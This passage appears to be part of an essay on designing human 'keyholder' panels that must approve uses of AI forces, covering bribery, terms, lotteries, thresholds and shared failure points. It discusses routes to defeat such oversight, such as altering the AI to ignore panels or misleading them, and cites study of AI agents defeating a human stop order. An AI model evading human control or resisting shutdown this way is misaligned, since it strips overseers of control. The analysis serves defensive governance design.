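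Several bodies could share the appointments, for example the courts and the opposing parties in a legislature. If none of them filled more than two of seven seats, no single body's appointees could give four approvals by themselves. But each body may appoint its own loyalists, and a quarrel between the bodies could leave seats empty. In the United States, the courts might also strike down a law that protected such appointees from dismissal by the President.

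A keyholder who wants a second term has to please whoever grants it. *Judicial independence and impartiality* (Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy, 2023) finds that after the European Court of Human Rights ended renewable terms, more of its judges' opinions criticised the states that had appointed them and fewer defended those states. Evidence from the European Union's Court of Justice, where terms are renewable, is more mixed. *Shaping the Bench* finds that governments consider ideology when deciding whether to reappoint a judge, even though the judges vote in secret. But governments also want influential judges, so reappointment rates stay high, and the study questions whether renewable terms weaken independence. That is less reassuring for keyholders, because a ruler who wants an unlawful approval has little reason to reappoint a capable person who refuses to give it.

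Staggered terms would slow a ruler who had gained control of appointments. If keyholders served seven years and one seat fell vacant each year, he would need four years to appoint four of them, unless some left early. By contrast, Justin Sun replaced all twenty operators on Steem within an hour.

The end of a fixed term is a weak point. Suppose a keyholder's post is worth $150,000 a year more to her than her next best job, and her discount factor is 0.9. Losing her next five years in the post would cost her about $553,000, but losing only one would cost her $135,000. Near the end, she therefore has less to fear from dismissal, whether a ruler threatens it or a court would impose it for taking a bribe. She will also be looking for another job, which the ruler may be able to provide.

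### Expiring consent and the default

Keyholders keep their leverage over a ruler if their consent expires and must be renewed. But a ruler who will need them again can also make believable promises to pay them, so renewal works better if different people decide each time.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a similar problem for AI chips that run only under rules agreed by several states. In their basic design, the rules last perhaps three months, and the chips lock if nobody renews them. All the approving states must sign new rules, but a majority can extend the old ones, so no single state can make demands of the others by refusing an extension. A group still could, since with three approvers, any two could withhold an extension and make demands of the third.

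A keyholder scheme could likewise require six of seven approvals to give AI forces new powers but only four to continue existing ones. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that a chip whose rules have expired could fall back on a restrictive baseline instead of locking, though they expect this to be very hard to build at first. AI police could similarly lose authority to use force but keep carrying out rescues.

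A default of stopping removes the ruler's reason to leave seats empty, at the price of halting lawful operations too.

### Secret votes and public requests

A scheme can publish the ruler's requests while hiding how each keyholder voted. Hiding the votes defeats bribes that depend on whose vote was decisive, though it also hides corrupt keyholders from the public. Secret voting does not protect against a ruler who appoints keyholders whose opinions he already knows.

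If requests for keyholders' approval are made public, opponents will learn of them and could bid against the ruler, who would then have to pay more for approval. Forethought's post on government deployment argues that takeovers typically require secrecy because too many people would otherwise object, but that openness is unlikely to help against a sudden takeover with advanced military technology.

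The obvious drawback is that publishing a military plan would warn the enemy. The same post proposes that AI systems automatically report suspicious behaviour to an oversight body, such as a special court or a congressional committee. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would include legislators from all major parties among those who receive sensitive information. But a smaller audience is easier to silence. One compromise would be to immediately publish requests to use force at home and delay publishing those concerning foreign enemies.

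### Counting the people who must be captured

Requiring approval from a second body helps only if capturing the first does not also capture the second. Suppose two panels of seven must both approve an operation, each by at least four votes. If the panels have no members in common, the ruler must win over eight people. A shared member counts towards both thresholds, so with three shared members he needs only five people. With four, he needs only four people, the same as with one panel.

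Software can enforce a rule that approvals must come from different people. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes such a scheme for decisions about halted AI agents, which requires a set number of signatures and rejects a second one from the same person. The scheme cannot detect that a signer took a bribe, because a keyholder's signature is valid even when the decision is malicious.

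Panels with different members may still share a weakness. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, study how groups of AI agents can defeat a human order to stop. They look for the smallest coalition that can do so, and also count how many separate points of failure are involved, since calling two parts independent does not make them so. The same method works for keyholders if we list every way of getting an unlawful operation past the scheme. Here is an imaginary example:

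| Way past the two panels | Fewest people the ruler must capture |
|---|---|
| Win four approvals on each panel | 8 |
| Change the AI so that it ignores the panels | 2 engineers |
| Replace both panels with willing members | 1 official who appoints them |
| Mislead both panels | 1 head of the office that briefs them |

The scheme is only as strong as the lowest number in the table, which is one, or zero if the ruler makes the appointments himself. Adding a third panel or raising the threshold would change only the first row, so designers should start at the bottom of the table. They should also check whether keyholders rely on the same tools. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that checks that rely on the same model, data or mistaken assumption may fail together. If all fourteen keyholders used one AI system to summarise requests, whoever controlled it could deceive them all.

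The number of keyholders does not measure how much it would cost to buy them. Two engineers with strong principles might be harder to buy than eight officials, and in Peru, bribing a single television owner cost more than bribing dozens of politicians.

### Drawing keyholders by lot

A lottery could choose the keyholders only after the ruler makes a request. He needs to buy four members of a standing panel with a 4-of-7 rule. If a lottery will draw the seven from a pool of 500, he does not know in advance which four to buy.

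Suppose he has already secured some members of the pool, and let *p* be their share of the 500. The chance that the lottery draws at least four of them is approximately

**35p⁴(1 − p)³ + 21p⁵(1 − p)² + 7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷.**

The four terms are the chances of drawing exactly four, five, six and seven people he has secured. The coefficient 35, for example, is the number of ways to choose four places out of seven. If he has secured 360 people, *p* is 0.72 and the terms are 20.6%, 31.9%, 27.3% and 10.0%, which add up to 89.8%. The formula treats each draw as independent, but nobody can be drawn twice, and accounting for this raises the total to 90.0%.

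If all seven must approve, the probability of getting approval is *p*⁷. For that to reach 0.9, *p* must be about 0.985, which means securing 493 people.

| Approval threshold | People needed on a standing panel | People needed in the pool of 500 for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | about 360 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | about 415 |
| 6 of 7 | 6 | about 461 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | about 493 |

A large pool helps a ruler who chooses from it, because he can search for the most willing people. If each of 500 people independently has a 2% chance of being willing to approve an unlawful operation, there is a 99% chance that the pool contains at least four such people. A ruler who could identify them could put them on the panel, whereas a lottery would seat four or more of them about once in 190,000 draws.

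A lottery that refilled the panel every year, no matter who ruled, would also undo the loyalty norm, because a keyholder would have the same prospects under any ruler. The ruler would then have to spend his whole budget to keep the loyalty of keyholders who could help replace him, as he does when he picks a new panel at random every year.

The lottery hinders bribery mainly by forcing a briber to approach many people. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting him, approaching four would carry a 4% risk of exposure and approaching 360 a 97% risk. The bribes themselves need not be expensive. Paying 360 people $1 million each in advance would cost $360 million, but promising $1 million only to those who are drawn and approve would cost at most $7 million.

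A ruler could also repeat a refused request until he drew a favorable panel. If he had secured 100 of the 500 keyholders, each panel would have only about a 3% chance of including at least four of them. But over 20 requests, each with a new panel, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 48%. A refusal would therefore have to block similar requests for some time, which could also delay a lawful operation that the first panel had wrongly refused.

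Most of the protection disappears if the ruler can reach the seven after the draw, because he then needs only four people again. The blockchain Algorand was designed to avoid this problem in the small committees that approve its records. *Algorand* (2016) notes that an attacker too weak to corrupt a third of all users could certainly corrupt a whole committee. The system therefore lets members learn privately that they have been selected and replaces them after each step, so their work is finished by the time anyone can identify them.

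Wang (2019), in *Another Look at ALGORAND*, objects that members of a secretly drawn committee could reveal themselves to get paid, so an attacker would only have to advertise a reward. A secret draw may therefore protect keyholders better against threats than against bribes, since they can stay hidden from a threat but may come forward for money. According to the survey *SoK: Scalability Techniques for BFT Consensus*, some other blockchains replace their committees at intervals, on the assumption that corrupting members takes time. A panel of keyholders could similarly leave little time for bribery by deciding within hours, in isolation, but it would also have less time to investigate.

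Political theorists disagree about whether people chosen by lot are easier to corrupt. In *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (2020), Landa and Pevnick argue that randomly chosen legislators would be freer than elected ones to sell their influence, because they could not hope for re-election. An industry could reward them with jobs after they left office. Short terms would make them depend on permanent officials for information, while long terms would give lobbyists more time to win them over.

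Bagg (2022), in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, shares these doubts about legislatures but thinks lotteries suit narrower tasks. He proposes juries of citizens who would serve for a few days or weeks, hear both sides, and answer a yes-or-no question about whether officials had favoured a private interest. Powerful people could not influence who was selected or offer to advance the jurors' careers, so they would have to resort to cash or violence, which are easier to police.

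Keyholders would have a task like this if they had to decide whether a request broke a ban on using AI forces against citizens. People with a few days' preparation would find it much harder to judge whether a military strategy was wise. Bagg's argument also assumes that someone will police the cash and violence, but a ruler who controls the police may prevent this. And although a lottery prevents anyone from selecting keyholders for corruption, it also prevents selecting them for courage or expertise.

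If the ruler decides which 500 people are eligible for the lottery, he can fill the pool with supporters, and whoever is drawn will be a supporter. A pool of all adult citizens would avoid this, but its members would lack security clearances. *Earning a social license for transformative AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, gives randomly selected citizens the slower task of choosing a few sets of principles for AI models. Companies would have to adopt one of these sets to win federal contracts.

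### How keyholders could misuse their position

Keyholders could use their position to enrich themselves. Landa and Pevnick warn that people chosen by lot might vote themselves higher pay and longer terms. Another body should therefore set keyholders' pay, and they should have formal power only to accept or refuse a request. They could still demand favours privately, and a high threshold makes this easier because fewer of them are needed to block an operation.

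A high threshold also makes it harder to approve an urgent defence in time. The last column below assumes that each of seven keyholders independently has a 90% chance of being reachable.

| Approval threshold | Keyholders who can block an operation | Chance that enough are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 99.7% |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 97.4% |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | 85.0% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 47.8% |

An attack on communications would make these figures worse. Standing orders could let AI forces repel a foreign attack, with approval required only for other uses. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar tentatively suggest a complete ban on AI weapons firing at citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any insurrection. That would avoid the need to find keyholders in a domestic emergency, but a ruler might describe protesters as foreign agents.

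Busy keyholders may approve requests without reading them. Nobody could keep up with 30 requests a day if each took an hour to understand. For research on AI, Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing some ambiguous work by default but recording it for later review. Keyholders could then concentrate on the most dangerous requests. Auditors might also submit fake unlawful requests to see who approves them.

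Keyholders may also fail to understand what they read. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) points out that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and the people they govern have comparable mental abilities. If an AI system can devise a plan whose purpose no human recognises, approval from seven honest keyholders may not protect anyone.

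The keyholders could even become the new rulers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar discuss a committee that would interpret unclear rules for AI systems, and warn that the committee could stage a coup if powerful AI systems deferred to it completely. If a supreme court claimed the powers of the legislature and the executive today, the army would be unlikely to support it, but an obedient AI army might. Keyholders who can only veto are less dangerous than those who can give orders. The AI should also refuse clearly unlawful operations, even when every keyholder approves.

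### Sharing power more widely

Besides panels, Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to have strong, independent boards and to preserve employees' influence even after AI could replace them. They would also divide authority among companies, governments and countries. They are especially hopeful about contracts that let a company and a government each veto dangerous projects, because such contracts would be relatively easy to introduce.

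They would also share access to the AI itself. Systems that give strategic advice should usually be widely available, so that no leader has far better advice than everyone else. Cyber capabilities should go first to people who protect critical systems. Military capabilities are too dangerous to distribute widely, but several government bodies should oversee them. A country should also buy its military AI from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could subvert enough of it for a coup.

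A panel relies on a few people to restrain someone who may control all the force. Wider sharing gives other people the means to resist him. Keyholders are then more likely to refuse his orders, because someone could protect them afterwards, and he has more reason to fear losing their support, because he still faces rivals. But more people could also misuse dangerous systems or leak them to terrorists and foreign enemies. Wider sharing also doesn't determine who may order a particular group of weapons to fire, so something like keyholders is still needed.

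Sharing authority between organisations fails if their leaders cooperate. One of the two largest risks in nonplus's estimate is a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company. A contract that gave each of them a veto would not protect against this, so a third party, such as the legislature or an allied government, would also need a veto.
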